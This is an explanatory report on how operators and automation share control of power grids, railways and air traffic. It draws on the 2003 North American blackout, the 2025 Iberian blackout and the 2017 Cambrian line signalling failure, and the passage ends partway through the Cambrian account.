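# Human and AI control of power grids, railways and air traffic: reliability and shared operation

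## How people and machines share control of grids, railways and airspace

People and software share control of electricity grids, railways and airspace. In each sector, an operator is a person who runs a network from a control room. The operator monitors the network on screens, decides what to change, and sends commands to equipment or instructions to drivers and pilots. Software gathers measurements, raises alarms, forecasts problems and sometimes carries out routine actions by itself. Each network also has a safety layer, which is equipment that automatically acts or blocks an action, whatever the operator has proposed. Network companies are now adding AI assistants, which are software built on machine learning or search that proposes actions for the operator to accept, change or refuse.

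Operators in all three sectors work under time pressure with incomplete information, and a local decision can have effects far away. But the sectors differ a good deal in their safety layers and in how much harm a bad decision can do before any equipment stops it.

### The grid control room and the N-1 criterion

A transmission system operator (TSO) is the organisation that runs a high-voltage grid. Its control room staff can monitor every line and substation remotely and switch most of this equipment from their desks. Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, describe the job as keeping three things within limits around the clock. The current in each line must stay below what the line can safely carry. Voltage must stay between roughly 90% and 110% of its nominal value. Generation must match consumption at every moment, and the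 frequency of the alternating current (50 hertz in Europe) shows whether it does. A deviation of about 2 hertz would probably bring down the whole grid.

Heat limits how much current a power line can carry. Heating rises with the square of the current, so an overloaded line warms quickly, expands and sags towards the ground, where the current may jump to whatever is below. Disconnecting the line removes that danger, but the power it was carrying moves at once to the remaining lines and may overload one of them. A chain of such overloads is called a cascading failure, and it can turn a single fault into a blackout.

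The main safeguard against cascading failures is the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must stay within its limits after losing any single element. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, share a flow of 120 megawatts, so each carries 60. If lightning takes one out, the other must carry all 120, which is over its limit. This grid fails the criterion even while both lines are working. With a third identical line, each carries 40, and losing any one leaves the other two with 60 each, so the grid passes. An operator may therefore have to intervene when every reading is within limits.

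Meters don't show this kind of weakness, so operators depend on software to find it. State-estimation software fits a model of the grid to the incoming measurements. Contingency-analysis software then removes the elements on a prepared list from that model, mostly one at a time, and calculates where the power would go. The European Union's 2017 guideline on transmission system operation requires every transmission system operator to run this analysis at least once every 15 minutes. If any loss on the list would break a limit even after the available countermeasures, the grid is in the "alert state". An actual breach puts it in the "emergency state". The grid also enters the emergency state if the tools for monitoring, switching or security analysis are unavailable for more than 30 minutes, even if every line is in service.

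The criterion has exceptions. Under the same guideline, a TSO need not meet it during switching sequences or while preparing and carrying out countermeasures. Unless a member state decides otherwise, the criterion also does not apply where the consequences would stay local. Much of an operator's work takes place under another allowance in the guideline, which permits a temporary overload after a loss if the TSO has a response ready and can complete it within the time that the equipment can withstand the overload.

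Kelly and colleagues rank the possible responses by cost. Switching a line in or out and changing how lines connect inside a substation (a topology action) are both cheap. A topology action redirects power without paying a generator. Redispatch, or instructing power stations to produce more or less than the market had arranged, costs money. Disconnecting customers is the last resort.

Short circuits must be cleared too quickly for people to take part. Protection relays, devices that measure current and voltage at the equipment they guard, detect the fault and open circuit breakers to isolate it. In Britain, a connection agreement cannot require a generator at 400 kilovolts to clear a fault in less than 80 milliseconds, according to National Grid's *GC0023* (2015), a consultation on the rules for connecting to the grid. If the main protection fails, back-up protection must clear the fault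 within 300 or 800 milliseconds, depending on the connection. If a breaker sticks, a further scheme must trip the neighbouring breakers within another 200 milliseconds. The target for successful tripping is at least 99%, so the rules allow for occasional failures, which the next layer is meant to catch. However, back-up protection tends to disconnect more of the grid than the main protection would have.

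### Signallers, dispatchers and the interlocking

Railway control involves two jobs, which some railways give to one person. A dispatcher decides the order of trains and how to reroute them, and a signaller sets the routes they run on. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), a paper with co-authors from grid, rail and air traffic companies, describes the dispatcher's problem as constant rescheduling. When a delay, a defect or short-notice maintenance disrupts a tightly planned timetable, the control centre changes a train's speed, path or platform. On a busy network, each change can disturb other trains for hours. Traffic management software helps dispatchers reschedule. The Rail Control System of the Swiss Federal Railways, for example, shows traffic in real time and offers routing options (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues,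 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*).

Railway safety rests on separate equipment called the interlocking, which blocks any route that would conflict with another. When a signaller requests a route, the interlocking checks that the track ahead is clear, that no conflicting route is in force, and that the points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) are set correctly. It then locks the points, and only after that can the signal change from red. Engineers normally build interlockings to safety integrity level (SIL) 4, the strictest of four grades that limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

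Train protection stops a train when the driver misses a red signal, which an interlocking cannot do. In the European Train Control System, a computer on the train receives limits on how far and how fast the train may travel, calculates the latest point at which it must brake, and applies the brakes if the driver does not.

As long as both systems work, a bad plan from a dispatcher or an AI assistant can delay thousands of passengers but cannot route two trains into each other. When equipment fails, a signaller may authorise a driver by radio to pass a red signal. Safety during that movement depends on the rule book and the care of the signaller and driver instead of the interlocking.

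### Controllers, separation and collision avoidance

An air traffic controller directs the aircraft in a sector, a block of airspace small enough for one controller or a small team to handle. A supervisor decides when to split a busy sector or merge quiet ones. Mussi and colleagues report that supervisors have no integrated software to support this decision and rely on information scattered over several platforms.

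The controller's central duty is to keep aircraft apart by at least the separation minimum. For aircraft under radar control at cruising height, this is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Near airports, the horizontal minimum is often 3 nautical miles. No equipment enforces the minimum the way a railway interlocking enforces a route, so a controller can clear two aircraft to the same height on crossing paths. Ground software called short-term conflict alert projects the aircraft's tracks forward and warns the controller of a likely loss of separation, usually no more than about two minutes ahead.

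The last defence against a mid-air collision is an airborne collision avoidance system, such as TCAS, the best-known version. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time to their closest approach. It first alerts the pilots to the traffic, then, roughly 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, instructs them to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. The controller has no part in this exchange and may learn of it only when a pilot reports it. On most aircraft the pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves, so this safety layer, unlike a relay or an interlocking, still depends on a person to act.

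### Time scales

The three safety layers also differ in their fallback options. Stopping trains is usually enough to make a railway safe. Aircraft in flight cannot stop, and disconnecting a power line to protect it increases the load on the others. The table compares the time scales of the three sectors.

| Time available | Grid | Railway | Air traffic | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about a second | Relays and breakers isolate a fault | Interlocking blocks a conflicting route | | Equipment only |
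| Seconds to a minute | Automatic reserves steady the frequency | Train protection applies the brakes | Onboard system instructs the pilots | Equipment, drivers and pilots; the control room only rarely |
| Minutes | Switching to relieve an overload | Holding or rerouting trains after a failure | Changing an aircraft's course or height; rerouting flows | Operators, under pressure |
| Up to a few hours | Starting a power station | Rerouting around an obstruction | Replanning sectors | Operators, with time to compare options |
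| A day ahead or more | Forecast studies and outage plans | Timetable changes and maintenance | Flow plans, up to a week ahead | Planners and operators |

Control-room operators mainly make decisions that play out over minutes or longer. Mussi and colleagues describe the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line can bear an overload for 20 minutes and a power station needs 15 to change its output, the operator has 5 minutes to choose that remedy. A switching action that takes one minute leaves 19. Operators must therefore decide on slower remedies earlier, using forecasts that may turn out wrong. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) make the same point about generation, which can take hours to start, in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, written at the French transmission system operator RTE. RTE's operators work with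 day-ahead studies and then with forecasts in five-minute steps over the next few hours. In air traffic control, according to Mussi and colleagues, supervisors plan sector changes one to two hours ahead and handle surprises such as sudden staff illness within minutes.

### Four functions that a machine can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided an operator's work into four functions: sensing (gathering information), analysis (working out what the information means and what is likely to follow), choice of an action, and the action itself. Designers can automate each function to a different extent. For choice, a computer may list the options, recommend one, carry out its recommendation once the operator approves, carry it out unless the operator objects within a set time, or act without consulting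 the operator. A single number describes a system's degree of automation badly because the degree depends on how much of each function the machine does.

Contingency analysis on the grid automates sensing and analysis, while the operator chooses a remedy and gives the command. Automatic route setting on the railway covers all four functions for trains that run to plan. The software reads the trains' positions, compares them with the timetable, selects the next route and requests it from the interlocking. The conflict alert in air traffic control automates only sensing and analysis, so the controller has to find a solution and tell the pilot, who has to carry it out.

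One-dimensional scales are still common. Public transport uses five grades of automation, from GoA0 (manual driving without automatic protection) to GoA4 (trains with no staff on board). Marot and colleagues place their planned grid assistant closest to GoA2, semi-automatic operation, but object that such grades leave out how operators work with one another. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, look back on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in process control and conclude that human-factors models had little value in predicting how well people would perform. The four functions are therefore probably safer to use for describing a system than for predicting how well its crew will perform.

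### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of how automation affects operators. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators still have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation weakens their ability to do both.

Operators need skill to take over from automation, and that skill fades without use. An operator who has spent months watching may have become inexperienced and make corrections that overshoot. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Operators must also know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called suddenly to an automated plant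 has no such preparation and must make decisions with very little information. Yet a takeover usually means that something unusual has happened, so the person needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Laboratory studies had found that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Good automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. When a computer decides faster and on more data than any person could, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention,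 may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier research, mostly on process plants and flight decks, and reports no new experiment. Its argument is weaker where people still do much of the routine work. A grid operator who switches lines every day remains actively involved, and Bainbridge accepts that people who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. This suggests that the danger grows as assistants take over ordinary decisions. Marot and colleagues, who want such an assistant, count over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging effects it could have in a control room.

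Later research named two of the weaknesses that Bainbridge described. The first is poor situation awareness. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator can read every number correctly and still miss that one more fault would start a cascade. The second is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. An operator shows it by carrying out bad advice or by assuming that all is well because no alarm has sounded. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse" and link it to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. They call the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". Correcting one can easily produce the other, since an operator who has learned to distrust false alarms may ignore a true one.

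### Why operators want AI help

Despite these risks, grid operators want more automation, mainly because of wind and solar power. Its output changes with the weather and shifts the pattern of flows, so remedies that worked last year may not work now. Marot and colleagues add that European grids are ageing and that public resistance slows the building of new lines, which forces operators to run the grid closer to its limits. They describe control rooms with dozens of screens, where staff receive a lot of information but very little advice on how to act on it. An operator may need months to learn an unfamiliar system.

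Railway traffic is getting denser, with fast, slow and freight trains sharing the same tracks. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite projected air traffic growth of 2% a year and identify controllers' ability to monitor traffic as the main limit on airspace capacity. More air traffic therefore requires either more controllers, who take a long time to train and certify, or tools that let each controller handle more aircraft.

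Operators also have too many possible actions to check. A grid with 100 substations, each of which can run either joined or split in two, has 2<sup>100</sup> arrangements, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and no control room can simulate more than a tiny fraction of them. Kelly and colleagues say that operators rely instead on experience and a mental picture of the grid, and that low-cost topology actions go unused as a result. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) points out that each action also changes which actions will be available later, while faults, weather and measurement errors keep the future uncertain. Marot and colleagues hoped that an assistant would let operators use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility and limit the rise in operating costs to a few percent instead of a doubling, though neither figure was measured.

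Much of the research on such assistants uses reinforcement learning, which means training a program by trial and error in a simulator, with a score as the only guide. At each time step *t* the program observes the state of the simulated network, *s<sub>t</sub>*, takes an action, *a<sub>t</sub>*, and receives a reward, *r*. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that leads from states to actions, so as to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

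$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much weight later rewards carry. Because the score adds up rewards over time, a switching action that relieves a line now but causes an overload in an hour can score worse than a less obvious one, which is why the method appeals to people who study grids and timetables. The program is trained only to maximize this score, so its designers have to express cost, security and every other aim in it. They also have to train the program on a simulated network, because learning by trial and error on a real one could cause blackouts.

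## Two blackouts: the failed alarms of 2003 and the fast collapse of 2025

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) puts the number of people affected at 55 million. Operators in both events relied on conventional monitoring software. In 2003 they had about an hour to act but did not know their alarms had stopped working. In 2025 the final collapse took less than half a minute.

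### What a state estimator does

Raw measurements are a poor guide to the condition of a grid. Some meters are slightly wrong, some readings arrive late, and many points have no meter at all. A state estimator is a program that looks for the one condition of the network that best fits all the readings together. It describes that condition by the voltage at every substation, because these voltages and the known properties of the lines determine every flow. Let *x* stand for all the voltages, *z<sub>i</sub>* for one reading, *h<sub>i</sub>(x)* for the value that this reading should have if *x* were true, and *σ<sub>i</sub>* for the usual error of the meter. The program searches for the *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

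$$J(x)=\sum_{i}\left(\frac{z_i-h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^{2}$$

Dividing by *σ<sub>i</sub>* gives accurate meters more weight. Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines take it out. Equally accurate meters read 100 megawatts on the incoming line, and 58 and 45 on the outgoing lines. The readings cannot all be right, since they add up to 103 megawatts leaving and only 100 arriving. The best fit is 101 in, and 57 and 44 out, which changes each reading by 1 megawatt.

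The calculation also depends on knowing which lines are in service. If the model still includes a line that has tripped (disconnected automatically), it predicts a flow on that line and too little flow on the lines around it. No set of voltages then fits the readings, and the program reports a large mismatch or finds no solution. Contingency analysis, which tests the grid against the N-1 criterion, starts from the estimator's result, so operators lose that test as well when they don't have a good estimate.

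### Two monitoring failures in one afternoon

FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was its reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees the grids of several companies and warns them of developing problems. American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring grid, with PJM as its reliability coordinator.

MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes. At about 12:15 the program produced a large mismatch because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to find the problem, corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 13:00, but then forgot to switch the automatic runs back on and went to lunch. Staff noticed the mistake at about 14:40, but the next runs also failed, because another line, in southern Ohio, had tripped at 14:02 and no data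 link carried its status to MISO's model. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the cause, and a MISO operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service. About 20 minutes later the operator called PJM to check. The estimator and the contingency analysis worked again at 15:41 and were running automatically by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

The loss of the southern Ohio line barely changed the flows in FirstEnergy's grid, but the missing data disabled a tool that could have warned FirstEnergy. MISO considered both programs still under development, which may explain why their absence caused so little concern.

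FirstEnergy's own alarm program stopped shortly after 14:14. In The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), GE Energy, which made the software, attributed the failure to a race condition, a programming error whose effect depends on the exact timing of two processes running at once. The error let both processes write to a shared data structure at the same time, when only one should have been able to change it. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

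The error occurred only when the two processes collided within a window of milliseconds. GE's engineers searched about a million lines of alarm code and could reproduce the crash only by adding delays to slow the system while they fed it alarms. They found the error about eight weeks after the blackout. Mike Unum, a GE manager, said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the error, and he doubted that more testing would have revealed it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, disagreed with this kind of reasoning and blamed manufacturers for ignoring extensive research on how to design robust software.

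While the alarm program looped, unprocessed data piled up behind it. The server that hosted it failed at 14:41, and a backup server took over automatically. A backup server is good protection against broken hardware, but this transfer moved the alarm program across still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Pen recorders on the control room wall kept rolling and drew flat lines at the last valid value.

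The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed that every expected process was running, so they believed the repair had worked. The alarm program was running but still frozen. The computer staff had not told the control room about the failure and did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again.

When no alarms sound, an operator cannot tell whether the grid is normal or the alarm system has failed. Engineers can solve this problem by making the alarm program send a regular signal to a separate device, which sounds a warning when the signal stops. FirstEnergy's alarm system could not report its own failure. Most of the control system still worked, and it kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP. FirstEnergy's operators could have read these measurements by searching through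 individual displays, but they had no reason to search because they did not know that the alarms had failed.

### The hour before the cascade

The table shows the main events on the grid alongside the information that reached FirstEnergy's operators. All the lines listed run at 345 kilovolts.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | The Eastlake 5 power station unit (597 megawatts) trips | Operators ask other stations for voltage support |
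| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | No alarm; AEP calls at 14:32 to ask about it |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its rating | No alarm |
| 15:19 | | AEP calls again, with confirmation from its substation |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips at 88% of its rating | No alarm; power stations report voltage spikes from 15:35 and MISO calls at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line trips for good | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
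| 15:45 | Lower-voltage lines are failing around Akron | The shift supervisor warns a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star line trips | Too late for operators to stop the cascade |

The first three of these lines to trip had each touched a tree that had grown too tall beneath it, though none had exceeded its emergency rating. After the first tripped at 15:05, the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion. Industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to meet it again, but the next line tripped after 26 minutes.

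FirstEnergy had its own contingency analysis program, but it had caused problems since its installation in 1995, and staff ran it by hand when they had doubts about the grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded from interviews that the program was probably running that afternoon and that nobody consulted it. MISO received a signal that circuit breakers on the Harding–Chamberlin line had opened, but its display showed the change in breaker status without linking it to a lost line, and staff discovered the outage only that evening.

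Operators discounted the telephone calls because their own screens showed nothing wrong and no alarm had sounded, which was a form of automation bias. When AEP called a second time about the Star–South Canton line, FirstEnergy's operator answered that there had been no trouble and no alarm. Some of the evidence was also confusing. At 15:20, AEP dismissed its record of the first trip as a "fluke". At 15:45, a tree-trimming crew reported a fault but named the wrong line, and the operator could see that the line they named was still carrying power. At 15:56, FirstEnergy's staff still believed that the trouble was outside their grid: "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

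Poor working arrangements made it harder for operators to connect the warning signs. Operators kept separate handwritten logs, and the person responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for lines. Unlike many other control rooms, theirs had no wall map of the grid. None of the operators had practised emergencies in a simulator. Different people received the calls, and they rarely passed the information on.

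Once the main lines were out, their power moved to the 138-kilovolt network, where sixteen lines eventually failed. That pushed the Sammis–Star line above 120% of its rating. Its protection relay measured low voltage and very high current and, as designed, tripped the line as if there had been a distant short circuit. Relays elsewhere then tripped overloaded lines in the same way, and the cascade was over by 16:13. More than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down, and customers using 61,800 megawatts had lost supply. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost there range from 4 to 10 billion dollars.

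### New rules and tools after 2003

GE sent a software correction to more than 100 utilities in the autumn of 2003. In February 2004 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's standards body, ordered FirstEnergy and MISO to run state estimation and contingency analysis automatically at least every ten minutes. MISO also had to provide alarms for every critical line outage. NERC told grid companies across North America to give each operator at least five days of emergency training a year, with realistic simulations.

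The task force also recommended that computer staff never alter the effectiveness of a monitoring tool without the operators' consent, and that both groups train together to recognise abnormal behaviour in automated systems. It found that NERC had no power to enforce its standards and called for mandatory rules with penalties, which the US Congress provided for in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

### Spain and Portugal: a blackout caused by high voltage

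Bialek contrasts the 2025 Iberian blackout with those of 2003 and 2006, in which lines tripped one after another, and traces it to an overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage stability. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by the association of European transmission system operators, calls it the first event of its kind and the most severe on the European power system in more than 20 years.

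Voltage on a high-voltage grid depends largely on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the source and the electric and magnetic fields of lines and machines without doing useful work. Voltage rises near equipment that supplies reactive power and falls near equipment that absorbs it. A line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and supplies it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when the flow on long lines falls. Operators can hold the voltage down by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Generators can absorb it as well.

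Voltage in Spain became more variable from about 09:00 on 28 April. Shortly after 10:30, according to Modern Power Systems, part of the 400-kilovolt network briefly came close to 435 kilovolts, the upper limit in Spain, compared with 420 in Portugal. A higher limit leaves a smaller margin below the voltage at which generators disconnect to protect themselves.

In the last half hour before the blackout, power, voltage and frequency swung rhythmically during two periods. The first oscillation, at 0.63 hertz, began at about 12:03. An engineering professor quoted by Science Media Centre España attributes it to generators connected through power converters, the electronics that link solar panels and many wind turbines to the grid. The second began at about 12:19 and was a slower, natural swing between distant parts of the European network. Such swings are dangerous because they can grow until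 protection equipment separates the network.

Spanish and French operators responded under a common protocol by reducing exports from Spain to France and bringing extra lines into service in southern Spain. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the slides for the media briefing, concludes that these measures damped the oscillations. But the smaller exports left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and they did not reconnect them afterwards. The voltage was still within its permitted range, and each step was a reasonable response to the problem operators could see at the time.

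Shortly after 12:32 the voltage began to rise quickly. At 12:32:57 a transformer serving generators in the province of Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation that had also been absorbing reactive power. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. Every disconnection raised the voltage further and triggered more disconnections. Small rooftop solar installations also disconnected, so local networks drew more power from the transmission grid. In some places this reduced the load on transmission lines, which raised the voltage again.

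Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the Granada trip. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. According to Power Magazine, the last link, a direct-current line to France, was lost at 12:33:24. Meanwhile, automatic schemes had disconnected customers to halt the fall in frequency. This is the usual remedy when generation is short, but it tends to raise voltage, even when voltage is already too high. Digital Substation gives the total loss as 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

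### Manual and automatic control of voltage

In slides on the blackout, Gouverneur lists switching lines, switching reactors and capacitors, and changing transformer settings as manual actions, and the response of generators as automatic. The table adds ENTSO-E's findings on each in Spain.

| Means of control | How it worked | What happened on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors | Operators switched them | About 58% of capacity was in use at 12:32; the rest came too late |
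| Lines | Operators switched them | Operators used them against the oscillations, with a rise in voltage as a side effect |
| Conventional power stations | Automatic adjustment of reactive power | Some did not follow their required values closely enough |
| Wind and solar plants | Reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | No response to voltage; absorption fell whenever output fell |

Because the ratio was fixed, a solar plant that cut its output also absorbed less reactive power, even if the voltage was already too high. For example, a plant producing 100 megawatts and absorbing 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 10 units after cutting its output to 50 megawatts. Plants with no limit on how fast they could change output sometimes shifted the voltage about as abruptly as a switching operation.

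Conventional stations should have provided the automatic response, but they had to match their required reactive power only 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how they should respond to rapid changes, and owners faced no financial penalty if a station missed its target. Spain therefore had limited automatic voltage control that day and relied heavily on people to switch equipment.

ENTSO-E's briefing attributes the unused reactor capacity to the "processing time" of manual switching but gives no figure in minutes. An operator who reacted to the Granada trip had at most 22 seconds to notice it, choose a reactor, give the command and wait for the equipment to respond. The professor quoted by Science Media Centre España considers manual operation incompatible with events this fast.

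Mussi and colleagues describe a measure of this limit, the Last Time To Decide. If switching a reactor took two minutes from decision to effect, an operator would have had to decide by 12:31:19 to influence the grid before it lost synchronism. That was more than a minute and a half before the first large disconnection. A faster or better-trained operator could have shortened the two minutes somewhat but could not have responded to an event that had not yet happened.

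The panel therefore recommends dynamic voltage control by generators of all kinds, protection settings that suit the grid's needs, better detection and damping of oscillations, and emergency schemes that can handle rapid voltage changes. Enlit reports that the panel also looked at activating reactors automatically, since substantial capacity had stood idle while the voltage rose. The panel recommends that TSOs keep larger reserves of fast-acting reactive power and set their alarms to account for steep voltage changes.

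### Who was to blame for the Iberian collapse

The blackout soon led to a political dispute in Spain. Maturana and Blackburn (2026), writing for Euronews, report that the blackout raised doubts about the country's reliance on renewable energy and its planned closure of nuclear power stations. The government and some experts rejected the claim that these policies had made the grid vulnerable to a blackout.

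The expert panel regarded ineffective voltage control as the key phenomenon in the Iberian blackout. The simplest case against renewables is that Spain had too little inertia, which is the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency and which solar panels do not naturally provide. The expert evidence does not support this. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the UK Energy Research Centre, cites the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia. Renewable plants were still part of the voltage problem, because they did not respond to voltage. Strategic Energy (2025), a trade outlet, argues that they were technically able to do so but that regulations did not allow it. If so, the fault lay with rules that had not kept up with the mix of generation.

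Red Eléctrica, the Spanish TSO, blamed power stations. It maintains that its reactors and capacitors operated correctly and that such static equipment cannot replace the dynamic control that certain generators were legally required to provide (Red Eléctrica, 2025). The large electricity companies rejected this and blamed Red Eléctrica's planning. In its June 2025 report, the Spanish government found that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few stations able to control voltage and that some stations had absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

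The panel's findings partly support both sides. Some conventional generators diverged from their required values, and many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. But the reactors depended on slow manual switching, and a substantial part of their capacity was not in use. Red Eléctrica said they operated correctly, which may be true of the equipment but does not settle whether more of it should have been connected. The panel had 49 members, including one from Red Eléctrica, and its leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian TSOs. It expressly assigned no liability and left that to the national authorities. Red Eléctrica again denied any wrongdoing after the final report appeared (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*).

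### Would better advice have helped?

For most of the afternoon in 2003, operators had time to act on good advice. An hour passed between the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line and the loss of the Sammis–Star line. A working contingency analysis at 15:05 would have shown that the grid could not safely lose another element. The most effective response would have been to disconnect customers. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that cutting 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 might not have kept the Star–South Canton line from touching the tree beneath it, but would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. Later, the required cut grew to 1,500 megawatts, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load. The task force's modelling suggests that this cut could have averted the blackout at any time before 16:05:57, although the task force also warns that 15:46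 may already have been too late.

A recommendation alone would probably not have been enough. FirstEnergy's operators received several accurate warnings by telephone and dismissed them because they conflicted with what their screens showed. They would probably have taken a computer's warning more seriously, but a program on the same two servers would have stopped along with the alarms. A program that took its list of lines from MISO's model would have treated a tripped line as still carrying power. AI that suggests switching actions would have the same weakness, because its advice also depends on accurate information about which equipment is in service.

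The advice could also have been wrong. AEP and PJM had noticed the overload on the Star–South Canton line and were preparing to relieve it by cutting 350 megawatts of electricity trades between regions. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, but the line tripped within ten minutes of becoming overloaded. The task force found that the cut would have barely reduced the load anyway, because most of the power on the line was serving local customers. A calculation based on official line ratings also could not have predicted that a line would touch a tree at 44% of its rating.

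Even with correct advice, an operator would have had to black out part of Cleveland to prevent a larger failure. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for doing this and few breakers that let operators disconnect customers remotely. The task force recommended legal protection for operators who disconnect customers under approved guidelines, because fear of lawsuits or retaliation might make them hesitate. NERC required FirstEnergy to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts of load within ten minutes of an order.

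In Spain, advice could have made a difference only before the voltage began its final climb. After the second oscillation, operators had about ten minutes to connect more reactors. Software that had simulated the countermeasures' effects on voltage might have recommended this, but it would have had to do so while the voltage was still within official limits. It would also have needed accurate data on when generators would disconnect, because many of their protection settings did not match the written requirements. Even with such advice, an operator who feared another oscillation might have hesitated to connect reactors that had just been switched off because of low voltage.

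Better advice would therefore have been much more likely to help operators in 2003 than in 2025, and in both cases it would have required data that their software did not have. In the last seconds of the Iberian collapse, only automatic equipment could have held the voltage down. Because no one can check the actions of such equipment first, its design and control software must be highly reliable.

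## The Cambrian line signalling failure and how reliable safety software must be

On 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Welsh coast without the temporary speed limits meant to protect people at seven level crossings. A signalling computer had restarted the night before and lost the limits, but the signallers' display still showed the limits in force. No accident resulted. The fullest account is *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). The failure occurred in a safety layer whose specification allowed about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. No practical amount of testing can show that software is this reliable, so engineers depend on other evidence, which is much harder to produce for AI.

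### Four trains without their speed limits

Signallers at Machynlleth control the Cambrian lines, which have used a pilot installation of European in-cab signalling since 2011. The lines have no trackside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to travel along part of the line and the speed limits there. The driver reads these on a screen, and equipment on the train enforces them.

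Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions into a separate system called GEST, which stores them and passes them to the radio block centre. Seven restrictions were in force that October, all slowing trains near level crossings to give people time to see a train coming. Someone who first sees a train 200 metres away has 24 seconds to get clear if it is travelling at 30 km/h, but 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

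Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted automatically. Equipment on a train had requested a stretch of track that the train had already released and that was now assigned to another train. The software restarted whenever such a conflict occurred, which was 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary restrictions from the radio block centre's memory, and GEST should then have sent them again, but this time it did not. Signallers had to compare the restrictions on the GEST display with a printed list before clicking a button to let trains run. The display showed every restriction with a green flag, the button was active, and normal working resumed at about 23:19.

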